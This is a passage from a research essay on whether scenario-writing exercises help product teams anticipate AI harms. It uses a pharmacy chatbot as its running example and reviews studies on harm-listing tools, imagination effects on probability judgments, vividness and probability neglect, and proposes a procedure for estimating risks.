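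With only about 16 answers to each vignette, the tests could have missed moderate differences. Some students also ticked technology-facilitated violence when nothing violent had happened, so they may not have understood every category. Still, the results resemble those of the survey about Waso, where people named much the same consequences whether or not they had read what went wrong. Once people picture a patient waiting for a diagnosis, they seem to think of illness whatever is wrong with the software. The pharmacy chain might therefore get more varied answers by changing the situation than by changing the fault.

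Scenario-writing surveys are more demanding than checkbox surveys because participants have to make up the events themselves. *Anticipating Impacts* collected stories about generative AI in the news on a large scale, and Particip-AI, a 2024 survey method by Mun and colleagues, had members of the public reflect on broadly framed scenarios. Such surveys are good for gathering concerns from people outside the industry. But to show that writing a story brings out more harms, a survey also needs a comparison group that lists harms without writing one.

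### Old incidents and new products

Participants in different studies had different opinions of real incidents as prompts. Some of Farsight's users found the news reports irrelevant, whereas the workshop teams valued cases such as romance fraud through companion chatbots. How well the incidents matched the product probably explains much of this difference, and *RiskLens* aims to improve that match.

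The system compares a product with past incidents on eight features, including the technology, field of use and kind of user, and adds a score for how similar their descriptions are. For Selzy, an email marketing tool, it picked a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. Matching by text alone picked a case in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous challenge to a user.

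GPT-4o preferred the feature-based match in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%). The same model had labelled the examples used to train the system, so its judgments were not fully independent. One of the researchers judged 50 of the comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them. That is reassuring, although someone outside the project would have been a better judge.

The system did almost as well on products added between November 2024 and June 2026, with 128 wins in 150 comparisons. This shows that the matching still works on newer products, but not that the harms it pointed to occurred. The same collection could support a test of foresight, since it holds 346 incidents from the period up to October 2024 and 1,688 that the researchers added afterwards. Someone could list harms for a type of product using only the earlier cases, then count how many types of harm in the later cases were on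 the list. This would measure coverage, with all the biases of news reports.

Twenty-one graduate students and researchers also tried RiskLens. They drew a diagram of how they would assess a product's risks, used the system, and revised the diagram. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 qualities in the questionnaire, including completeness and confidence. They especially liked the generated scenarios, which scored 4.43 out of 5 for inspiration. But the study had no comparison group, only the participants rated the plans, and people usually prefer a plan they have just revised to the draft.

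### Which ingredients the studies tested

In the table, "varied" means that some participants had the ingredient and others had less of it or none. A study can show an ingredient's effect only if it varied that ingredient.

| Study | What differed | Concrete detail | Assumed failure | Viewpoint | Immersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Farsight or a guide | Varied, with other changes | Absent | Absent | Absent |
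| Govers and colleagues | AI help and method | Varied, with other changes | Absent | Another person's, in one method | Absent |
| Zhou and colleagues | Source of the starting list | Given to all | Absent | Taken by models only | Simulated by models only |
| Lee and colleagues | Machine suggestions | Given to all | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Tantalaki and colleagues | Setting, bias and stakeholder | Given to all | Given to all | Given to all | Absent |
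| *RiskLens* | Before and after use | Given to all | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| The Waso survey | Whether people read what went wrong | Given to all | Varied | Given to most | Absent |

None of these studies compares a first-person scenario with an abstract assessment or checks its lists of harms against later incidents. The study by Zhao and colleagues included people who had read stories and people who had not, but a language model wrote the stories, so the readers never had to imagine the events themselves.

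An experiment comparing the pharmacy chain's four prompts would fill the gap. If the number of harms people list has a standard deviation of about two, as the changes in the Google results did, the experiment needs 63 people per group, or about 250 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one harm between two groups. The chain would also need pharmacists to rate the harms, and it should check early that they agree more than Farsight's raters did.

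## Does imagining a harm make it seem more likely?

The pharmacy chain can't deal with every harm on its list before the launch, so someone has to estimate how likely each one is. The staff who wrote the list are the obvious people to ask, but someone who has spent an hour writing about Denise's Tuesday may think a wrong dose is more likely without having learned anything new about the chatbot.

### Imagined elections and football seasons

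Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, had 97 students imagine either that Jimmy Carter had won or that Gerald Ford had. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought he was more likely to win than the other group did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record didn't differ. Some students in both experiments also explained the imagined event, which made no further difference.

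Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) asked people to imagine winning a contest or being arrested. In both cases, people came to believe more strongly that the event could happen to them. They also had homeowners imagine enjoying cable television, who were then more likely to subscribe when they later got the chance.

Carroll's explanation was availability, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments of this kind and proposed instead that people who explain or imagine an event temporarily assume it is true and check how well it fits what they know. If so, any task that has people treat a possibility as true should raise their confidence in it, including the prompt about the chatbot that failed a year ago. In the premortem experiments, students lost confidence in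 a plan after imagining its failure. They may have found new problems, but Koehler's account suggests that imagining the failure may have been enough to make it seem more likely.

The effect can be large. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, gave students information about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter and asked how a taste for risk relates to success in the job. The information showed no relationship. Some students first explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, and others why they might make worse ones. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 13 (strongly positive), the first group averaged 10.12, the second 5.87, and students who explained nothing 8.24.

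Hirt and Markman list similar results for psychiatric patients, sporting events and people's own performance on puzzles, so the effect isn't limited to one task. Their own two main experiments had 307 and 548 participants, which is reassuring because researchers at the time didn't routinely register their study plans in advance. But most participants were judging matters they knew little about. A pharmacist who has dealt with dosing errors for 20 years may be harder to sway than a student who has just read about two firefighters.

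### Harms that are hard to picture

If people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can picture it, trying to picture an event that is hard to imagine should make it seem less likely. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985, reprinted 2002), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues tested this with a disease supposedly spreading on campus. For some students its symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and aching muscles, and for others they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the disease made it seem more likely when the symptoms were easy to picture and less likely when they were hard to picture.

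This matters for the pharmacy chain because some of its harms are much easier to picture than others. A patient collapsing on the stairs is easier to imagine than years of slightly worse answers in Spanish, or a region that gradually loses its pharmacists. Staff who try to imagine the harder ones and give up may decide that they won't happen. A scenario exercise could therefore change the order of the chain's list of harms as well as raise the likelihood ratings. Ratings of a student's chance of catching an invented disease are weak evidence for this, but the prediction is specific enough for the chain to check.

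### A better story and a smaller probability

Detailed scenarios can also lead people into the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. The chance that Denise takes a wrong dose is at least as high as the chance that she takes one because her clinic's update arrived late, since the first includes the second.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman showed that professionals can judge a specific scenario more likely than a broader event that includes it. In July 1982 they questioned 115 participants at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete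 suspension. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for both events. Among 245 students, the estimates were 2.2% for a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America and 3.1% for a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood.

The invasion gives the suspension a cause, and the cause makes the story easier to believe. But every detail is also one more thing that has to come true. Suppose someone at the chain writes this account of Denise's first year with the chatbot, and each step has an 80% chance of happening if the steps before it have happened:

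| Step | Chance that the story has held so far |
|---|---|
| Denise's clinic changes her warfarin dose on a Friday | 80% |
| The new dose doesn't reach the pharmacy record until Monday | 64% |
| Denise asks the chatbot for her dose over the weekend | 51% |
| The chatbot gives her the old dose | 41% |
| She takes it | 33% |

The whole story has a probability of 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. A reader who finds every step likely can easily conclude that the story is likely too, although there is about a 67% chance that at least one step is wrong.

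Tversky and Kahneman also warn about the reverse error. When a harm can happen in many unlikely ways, it makes a poor story, so people underestimate how likely it is. If there were 20 other ways for Denise to get a wrong dose, each independent of the others and each with a 3% chance, the chance that at least one happens would be 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. That is higher than the chance of the story in the table.

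Another of their experiments shows why the same exercise can help people list harms but mislead them about probability. Students had a minute to list seven-letter words. Those asked for words ending in "ing" wrote down 6.4 on average, while those asked for words with "n" as the sixth letter wrote down 2.9. Other students estimated how many such words they would find in four pages of a novel, and the median answers were 13.4 for "ing" and 4.7 for "n". Those estimates can't both be right, because every seven-letter word ending in "ing" also has "n" as its sixth letter.

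Tversky and Kahneman endorse using scenarios to stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but not as the main way to assess probabilities.

### Naming the possibilities

*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) explains a related error. Under this theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some "support", meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is A's support divided by the sum of A's and B's support.

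Suppose that for someone on the pharmacy team, "the chatbot causes a serious harm this year" has a support of 20 and "it causes no serious harm" has a support of 80. That person will put the probability of a serious harm at 20%. Asking instead about "a wrong dose, a data leak or any other serious harm" covers the same events, but naming two of them reminds the person of these possibilities and makes them more prominent. If this raises the support for harm to 30, the judged probability becomes 30 ÷ 110, or 27%. This is the unpacking effect. Listing reasons why nothing might go wrong, such as a pharmacist catching the error, can lower the estimate in the same way. If the list raises the support for "no serious harm" from 80 to 100 and the support for harm stays at 20, the estimate falls to 17%.

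Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested the theory on doctors and medical students in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*. They described a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen to 59 hospital doctors. Half of the doctors estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a longer list that also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%. Doctors with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these cover the same possibilities. They also put gastroenteritis at 16%, compared with 31% among doctors with the short list.

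In another test, 52 experienced doctors read about a 67-year-old man with a heart attack. Each judged the chance of one of four outcomes, and the averages were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these must happen, so the figures should add up to 100%, but they added up to 164%. All four were also higher than the frequencies in the medical literature. With only two possible outcomes, the total was close to 100%, as students asked for the man's chance of surviving his hospital stay put it at 78%, and those asked for his chance of dying during it put it at 21%.

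The wording also affected decisions. When a description of a woman with a fever and headache mentioned sinusitis as one of many possible diagnoses, 20% of students recommended a brain scan. When it mentioned four more diagnoses, 32% did.

Unpacking doesn't always raise estimates, though. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski compared general descriptions with detailed ones that covered the same events and found no evidence for the effect that support theory predicts. They hypothesize that people take a category to mean its typical members. If so, naming a typical harm would add little, because people already had it in mind, and naming a bizarre one could even make the whole category seem less likely. Much may depend on whether people had overlooked the examples but find them plausible once they see them. Doctors are unlikely to overlook appendicitis, so in the first of the doctors' tests,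 naming it probably mattered more by making it prominent than by reminding them of it.

### Scenarios and open-minded experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting experts' political predictions. Those he called foxes, who drew on many ideas, generally predicted better than hedgehogs, who relied on one big theory. Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open* discusses the exception, which involved scenario exercises. Consultants sell these to companies as a cure for overconfidence, and have clients write full stories about several different futures. When Tetlock had experts do something similar, they gave more probability to each future they explored, until their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than one, with the foxes affected most.

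Foxes' readiness to change their minds, usually a strength, may explain this. According to Collins's notes, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, foxes changed their minds after a surprising result by about 59% of the amount that probability theory prescribed, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. People who adjust readily to evidence may also adjust readily to a good story, even though a story isn't evidence. The pharmacy chain would probably pick its most open-minded staff for a scenario exercise, so it should take this finding seriously.

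When outcomes exclude one another, a total above one means that at least one estimate is too high. The chain could divide every estimate by the total, which would turn the doctors' 69% into 42%. That would make the numbers consistent but not accurate, because a future that nobody explored would still have too low a probability. The check doesn't work for harms that can happen together. A data leak and a wrong dose can both happen in the same year, so the probabilities on a list of harms can correctly add up to far more than one.

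### Estimates that began too low

Defenders of scenarios can reply that a higher estimate may be more accurate. The forecasters' two answers about the Soviet Union contradict each other, but either could be wrong. Someone who hadn't thought of an invasion of Poland may have set the chance of a suspension too low, and the scenario may have corrected that oversight. Developers rarely think of malicious use, so a story about a fraudster could correct a similar oversight by the pharmacy team.

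In the firefighter experiment, explaining an outcome moved students' estimates towards that outcome, which could make them more or less accurate. The information they were given contained no relationship between risk-taking and success, so the correct correlation was zero. Students who had explained nothing estimated 0.32, presumably because they expected firefighters to be bold. Those who had explained why risk-takers might do worse estimated −0.17, which is closer to zero, but those who had explained why risk-takers might do better estimated 0.65. The effect is hard to rely on because only someone who already knew the correct correlation could tell whether explaining had improved an estimate.

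Imagining a harm seems more useful when people then see a real figure for the risk. During the Covid pandemic, Sinclair, Hakimi and colleagues (2021) had people imagine a scenario involving the virus, estimate the risk of meeting an infected person, and then see the actual figure for their area. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes the project. People learned most when the figure surprised them, and imagining a scenario beforehand made them learn more from the surprise. This is good evidence for pairing stories with frequencies, but the researchers had local infection rates to show people, and the chain has no comparable figures for a chatbot that hasn't launched.

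### A second ending

Another reply is that people should imagine several outcomes instead of one. Hirt and Markman tested this by having some students explain two relationships between risk and success. Their averages were between 8.24 and 8.93 regardless of which two they explained or in what order. Students who had explained nothing averaged 8.24, so the second explanation removed the effect of the first. The students who explained two relationships were also about as likely to mention a third, unexplained one as the two they had explained. Hirt and Markman conclude that a second explanation gets people to consider other possibilities in general.

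Their next experiment was about a football game between two invented schools. Explaining why one team would win by a lot shifted students' predictions towards that team. Explaining a big win and then a narrow win by the same team brought predictions back to about where they had been, even though students still mainly remembered facts in that team's favour. In a third experiment, this worked only when the second outcome was plausible. For the chain, this suggests following "the chatbot failed and we withdrew it" with "the chatbot had minor problems and we kept it".

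Tetlock's experts also imagined several futures, and their estimates got worse. The form of the question may explain the difference. Hirt and Markman's students marked one point on a scale that ran from a win for one team to a win for the other. If imagining both wins makes both seem more likely, the two effects cancel out on such a scale. An expert who gives each future its own probability can raise all of them. The pharmacy chain needs separate probabilities, so it is closer to Tetlock's case, and imagining several stories may inflate several of its estimates.

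The other weakness is that the second explanation only removed the error that imagining had added. It returned students to their original estimate of the correlation, about 0.3, when the true correlation was zero.

Having several good explanations can also make some people feel they don't need more data. Litchfield and Fan (2007), in *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation*, gave people a case about a burger chain whose employees stole food and asked for one explanation or more than one. Some people who produced several reacted this way, although producing several also had benefits, such as more detailed alternatives and more willingness to look for information before acting. They note that rigorous studies of scenario planning are scarce, although managers and academics broadly agree that it works when done properly.

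A forecasting tournament that Tetlock helped organise, beginning in 2011, provided a larger test. Some volunteers learned to imagine new futures and consider more possibilities. Their training warned them against expecting too much change and against giving probabilities that add up to more than one. Others learned about probability, including looking up how often similar events had happened and averaging several estimates. Both groups predicted more accurately than untrained volunteers, but the probability training helped more. The organisers used probability training in the second season, and Moore, Swift and colleagues reproduce the module in a supplement to their study of the tournament. Scenario training with these safeguards evidently need not make forecasts less accurate. But a team with time for only one kind of training should learn to look up frequencies.

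### Listing first, estimating afterwards

The pharmacy chain could keep the stories for finding harms and use something else to estimate them. Letting the writers wait a day before estimating probably wouldn't be enough. Hirt and Markman cite an experiment by Anderson in which people were still more confident in a theory a week after explaining it. The estimates should therefore come from people who haven't written or read the stories. The procedure could run like this:

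1. One group writes scenarios, does a premortem and fills in the category form. Nobody in it mentions probabilities.
2. An editor turns every harm into one plain sentence that someone could later check, such as "In the first year, at least one patient has a serious bleed after taking an out-of-date dose from the chatbot." The editor merges duplicates, leaves out names and describes every harm in about the same detail.
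3. An analyst looks up how often each harm, or the steps leading to it, has happened in tests, in the chain's own records or at similar companies.
4. At least five people who took no part in the first step see the sentences and the frequencies. Each writes down an estimate privately, starting from the frequency and giving a reason for any change.
5. The editor takes the median, asks anyone far from it to explain, and lets everyone revise once.
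6. A year later, the chain compares the estimates with what happened.

The second step follows advice from Redelmeier and colleagues, who recommend comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail. If the list has a full account of Denise's weekend next to the two words "data leak", estimators will give the dose too much probability. The plain sentence should still include the cause, because an estimator who doesn't know that clinic updates arrive late could be as badly informed as someone who had never thought of the harm.

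The third step might work as follows for the bleed, using invented figures. The chain asks the chatbot 2,000 realistic questions about warfarin doses and gets an out-of-date answer four times, or once in 500. It expects 50,000 such questions a year, and so about 100 out-of-date answers. From its records of past dispensing errors, it estimates that one patient in 20 would take the wrong dose without noticing, and that one in 50 of those would have a serious bleed. That makes 0.1 serious bleeds a year, or roughly a 10% chance of at least one.

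The 10% is a starting point with a wide margin of error. Four errors in 2,000 questions are compatible with a true rate from about a quarter to two and a half times the observed one, so the yearly chance could be anywhere from 3% to 23%, even if the other figures are right. An estimator might go above 10% because the clinic's updates are slower over Christmas, or below it because the chain has since added a warning. The estimator hasn't seen the upsetting story about Denise, so it can't push their estimate up to 40%.

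Fraud is harder to estimate because the chain has no test for it. The analyst could look for comparable services, such as chatbots at banks, and count how many of them criminals copied in their first year. Public incident collections can supply cases, but they rarely record how many similar systems had no incident, and they miss harms that nobody reported. For some harms the best estimate will be a range as wide as 1% to 30%, which is still more useful than a precise number based on an imagined scenario.

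Counting people can prevent some logical errors. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second a higher figure, which is impossible. Asking first for the percentage of men over 55 reduced the error rate to 31%, asking "how many of 100 men" reduced it to 25%, and doing both reduced it to 11%. Someone working through the chain could likewise estimate how many of 1,000 warfarin patients will get an out-of-date dose, how many will take it, and how many will bleed.

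Stating a very rare harm as a count can give it too much weight. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* reports two experiments in which mock jurors gave more weight to a defendant's claim that a DNA match was a coincidence when they could easily imagine other people who would match. "One patient in 100,000" may similarly bring a particular patient to mind, while "0.001%" doesn't. The estimators can partly avoid this by multiplying the frequencies for each step, so that nobody has to judge directly how much one in 100,000 matters.

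These experiments support separate parts of the procedure, but the whole procedure doesn't seem to have been tested on AI harms. A simple test within the chain would give half of the estimators the plain sentences and the other half the full stories, with the same frequencies for both. If the two groups' estimates agree, the frequencies are enough to keep the stories from distorting the estimates, and the stories no longer need to be hidden. If the estimates differ, the gap shows how much the stories influence people who already have the facts, and outcomes a year later may show which group was closer.

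## Vividness and overreaction

Suppose the estimators, who never saw the stories, put the chance of a serious bleed in the chatbot's first year at 10%. The launch team still has to divide its time and money among all the listed harms, and someone who wrote about Denise collapsing may want to spend half the budget on preventing bleeds. Vivid stories could therefore distort a team's priorities even when its probability estimates are sound.

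People who worry about this often claim that vivid harms get more attention, that they influence decisions more than their probability warrants, and that duller harms get neglected as a result. Any of these claims can be true without the others. The team might talk about Denise all afternoon and still fix the faults in a sensible order. Or it might spend too much on her bleed but have enough budget left to cover everything else.

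### Measuring an overreaction

An overreaction is a response larger than a calibrated estimate of probability and severity would justify. If a story leads the pharmacy team to double its spending on dosing errors, that is an overreaction only when the new spending is more than the risk justifies. A study therefore needs a benchmark for the justified response to show an overreaction.

One benchmark for overreaction is consistency. Insurance against every cause of death can't be worth less than insurance against one cause, so anyone who would pay less for the wider cover has made a mistake, whatever the true risk. Another benchmark compares a precaution's benefits with its drawbacks, as in the argument over whether fear of flying after 11 September 2001 led more people to drive and die in crashes. Most experiments on persuasive messages, donations and AI headlines have neither benchmark, so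 they can show that a story influenced people but not that people overreacted.

### Vivid messages and single victims

In 1982, Taylor and Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence on whether concrete, emotional messages persuade better than dry ones, as most people would expect. They called the effect "weak if existent at all" (quoted in Blondé and Girandola, 2016, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*). In 1988, Taylor, Thompson and two colleagues reported experiments in which people rated vivid messages as more persuasive, but the messages changed their attitudes no more than dull ones did. Likewise, someone on the pharmacy team may call Denise's story powerful without having changed their mind.

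Blondé and Girandola pooled 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. Vivid messages shifted attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations and intentions by 0.39, but removing outliers reduced these effects to 0.17 and 0.22. The true effects may be smaller still, because the researchers had to leave out experiments that reported a non-significant result without giving the averages. The remaining results were also lopsided, which can be a sign of publication bias. A formal test narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07 for attitudes and 0.09 for intentions), and Blondé and Girandola concluded that such bias was unlikely, but with so few experiments, these results are better treated as a warning of possible bias.

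Vividness also changed attitudes more when the topic was positive than when it was negative, a difference of about 0.41 standard deviations. A vivid account of a patient the chatbot helped might therefore sway the launch team more than an account of one it harmed. Personal testimony seemed to affect intentions more than other kinds of vividness did, and concrete wording less, but only five of the experiments on intentions used testimony.

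Most of the evidence for the identifiable-victim effect, in which people give more to one named person than to many people described by statistics, has not held up. The effect would otherwise be a good reason to expect a story about Denise to attract more than its share of the budget. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists one replication of a well-known 2007 paper by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic. That replication, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, found that identifying the victim explained none of the variation in people's responses, or at most 0.3%.

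Other studies have also found that identifying victims has little or no effect. A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley found a correlation of only 0.05 across 41 results, which fell to 0.002 when Maier and colleagues corrected it for publication bias. Kogut and Ritov had found that identifying sick children made people more willing to contribute when there was one child, but not when there were eight. When other researchers repeated the experiment with 1,835 Americans, neither the number of children nor their names and pictures made a difference.

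These participants were deciding whether to give a few dollars to strangers, which differs from ranking faults in a product. Still, the results suggest that naming a victim does little by itself to change how people respond to a harm.

### Prices for small risks

The evidence on decisions is stronger, partly because some of it has a benchmark. For *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Rottenstreich and Hsee asked some people how much they would pay to avoid an experiment with some chance of a $20 penalty, and others how much they would pay to avoid one with some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median answers, as reported in Sunstein's *Probability Neglect* (2002), appear below with a consistency check. If the price for a 99% chance is right, the price for a 1% chance should be about a ninety-ninth of it.

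| Outcome | Price to avoid a 99% chance | Consistent price for a 1% chance | Actual price for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $18 | $0.18 | $1 |
| Electric shock | $10 | $0.10 | $7 |

People overpaid about fivefold to avoid a small chance of losing money and about seventyfold to avoid a small chance of a shock. A 1% chance of the shock accounted for most of what people would pay to avoid it, and raising the chance to 99% added only $3.

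Sunstein, a law professor, argues that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people concentrate on how bad it is and pay too little attention to how likely it is. He calls this probability neglect. It differs from the error in which imagining a harm makes it seem more likely. Someone on the pharmacy team could accept the 10% estimate for the bleed and still spend as much on preventing it as they would at 60%.

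The replication record is mixed here too. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* lists one attempt, part of the large international project Many Labs 2. It tested a different prediction from the same paper, that people prefer an emotionally attractive prize more when it is uncertain than when it is definite, and found a tiny difference in the opposite direction (0.08 standard deviations). That weakens the theory but doesn't test the prices for shocks. An experiment with real outcomes found some support for the theory. It matched unpleasant smells with the amount of money each person would pay to avoid them, and people took less account of probability when gambling with smells than with money.

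Sunstein's own experiment is weaker evidence than its central role in the argument suggests. He asked 83 law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either one in a million or one in 100,000, and half of the students read a gruesome description of the cancer. At the higher risk, the average amount students would pay rose from $71 to $194 with the plain description and from $133 to $241 with the gruesome one. Sunstein points out that these are rises of 173% and only 81%, though the difference was not statistically significant. In dollars, the rises are similar, at $123 and $108. On that reading, the gruesome description added roughly $50 to $60 at either level of risk, without making students much less sensitive to probability.

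The clearer result is that neither group came close to paying ten times as much to avoid ten times the risk. Emotion can't fully explain this. Sunstein cites an experiment by Kunreuther and colleagues in which people offered about the same insurance premium for risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million. Most people don't know how to interpret a very small probability on its own, so the pharmacy chain has good reason to show its team several harms side by side with the probability of each.

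Stronger feelings about one risk than another may also be reasonable when the probabilities are equal. In research by Sandman and colleagues, people felt far more threatened by nuclear waste than by radon, a natural radioactive gas, even when the risk was identical. Sunstein reports that the effect of outrage was nearly as large as that of a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Some of that gap looks like error, but people may also care that somebody else imposed the waste on them. Patients could likewise object more to an overdose caused by a chatbot they never asked for than to one caused by their own mistake, and the chain shouldn't dismiss that as a miscalculation.

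### Insurance against terrorism

*Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions* (Johnson, Hershey and colleagues, 1993) found that people would pay more for flight insurance covering losses from terrorism than for flight insurance covering losses from any cause. This is inconsistent, because the second policy also covers terrorism.

Sunstein's explanation is that the word "terrorism" brings disaster to mind so vividly that people stop thinking about probability. But Johnson and colleagues also found that people would pay more for hospital insurance covering "any disease or accident" than for insurance covering "any reason". The phrase "any disease or accident" is not especially frightening, so naming causes may simply have made them more prominent, as the longer list of diagnoses may have done for the doctors.

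The experiments don't show which explanation matters more. The pharmacy chain's editor writes plain sentences for the estimators, and the launch team would guard against both problems by using those sentences to set priorities too.

The experiments also don't show that people would pay too much for terrorism insurance. The two prices are inconsistent, but people may have offered too little for the wider policy. The choices were hypothetical, although Johnson and colleagues give examples from real insurance markets that suggest the same errors.

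### Deaths on the road

After 11 September 2001, many Americans stopped flying, and some of them drove instead. Driving the same distance is more dangerous, so their fear may have led to more deaths. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (Gigerenzer, 2004) tested this with three months of US transport data and concluded that avoiding planes had caused more road deaths than there were passenger deaths on the four hijacked flights. *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (Gigerenzer, 2006) extended the analysis to a full year and estimated about 1,600 extra road deaths, roughly six times the 256 deaths on the planes.

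The traffic figures fit the explanation. According to Science News' *9/11's Fatal Road Toll*, miles driven rose by nearly 3% in each of the last three months of 2001, much more than in any earlier month that year. The largest increases were on rural interstate highways, where people driving instead of flying would probably be. Road deaths in any given calendar month had been steady from year to year since 1996 and then rose substantially.

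A published response with the subtitle *An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?* questions Gigerenzer's inference. An ecological fallacy is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for their whole group. National totals can show that people flew less, drove more and died more often on the roads, but they can't show that the people who died were the ones who had given up flying. The rise on rural interstates makes Gigerenzer's explanation more plausible but doesn't prove it. A stronger test would compare regions where people had depended heavily on flying with regions where they had not.

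Even if Gigerenzer's count is right, it only measures how the decision to drive turned out. Nobody knew in October 2001 whether there would be more hijackings, so driving may have been a reasonable choice. Some people may also have avoided airports because of delays rather than fear. The case is good evidence that a precaution can be deadly, but weaker evidence that people were foolish to take it.

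The pharmacy chain could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose a story about Denise persuades the team to stop the chatbot from answering questions about doses. Some patients will ring a branch and get the right answer, but others will guess or ask a general-purpose chatbot that can't see their records. If the chain's chatbot gives an out-of-date dose once in 500 answers and the alternatives are wrong once in 100 on average, the precaution will cause more errors than it prevents. These figures are invented, but the team should estimate real ones before it removes a feature.

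### Stories of catastrophe and present harms

Critics of research on human extinction from AI often say that it distracts people from harms AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups differed in subject but not in tone.

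As the critics expected, the catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophic harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the headlines changed ratings of present harms compared with the control group, with p-values adjusted for the number of tests.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted p |
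|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

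Only the May result for impact suggests that reading about catastrophe distracts people from present harms. It narrowly missed significance, and the larger June experiment did not replicate it. The June figures imply a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so any real fall is probably small. People in the June experiment also thought present harms were more likely than catastrophic ones, whichever headlines they had read. If reading about catastrophe had a side effect, it more often made AI in general seem worse.

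This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people care less about ordinary harms. But participants could rate both kinds of harm as serious, whereas the pharmacy team can't spend the same two weeks of an engineer's time on both Denise's bleed and the Spanish answers. The bleed could distract the team from the Spanish answers even if everyone still believed those answers mattered.

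The evidence on institutions is harder to interpret. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that attention to present harms among policymakers and the public has stayed level or grown alongside the talk of extinction. However, interest in AI in general was growing at the time, and nobody knows how much more attention present harms would have received without that talk. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence that dramatic stories don't distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open whether they affect which subjects get funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

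An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* complained that superintelligence is easy to talk about because books on it contain wonderful stories, but the easiest risk to discuss isn't necessarily the greatest. In a meeting, ten people could easily discuss Denise's weekend for an hour, while "answers in Spanish are a bit worse" might be noted in the minutes with little discussion.

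The most dramatic story isn't always the most moving one, though. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) draw on earlier research and their own test of messages on 1,063 people. They argue that concern about AI rises when the subject is lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health, whereas stories of extinction have not led to sustained public action. Their aim is to mobilise the public, and a message can do that without reflecting the size of the risk. But if they are right, a nearby, believable harm is more likely than a remote catastrophe to dominate a product team's list.

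Researchers don't appear to have tested whether scenario exercises change how product teams divide a fixed budget. The pharmacy chain could test this by giving each team member 100 points to spread across the same 20 harms, with the estimated probability and severity beside each. Half of the team would read the stories first, and half would read plain sentences. If the story readers gave the bleed 30 points and the others gave it 15, the team could see which harms received fewer points from the story readers. An analyst's ranking by probability and severity would serve as the benchmark.

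### When alarm corrects a mistake

The best defence of vivid exercises is that product teams usually start out too confident. They have built the product and want to launch it, and most of them have never seen it hurt anyone. If a team worries too little, a vivid story may bring its concern closer to the right level.

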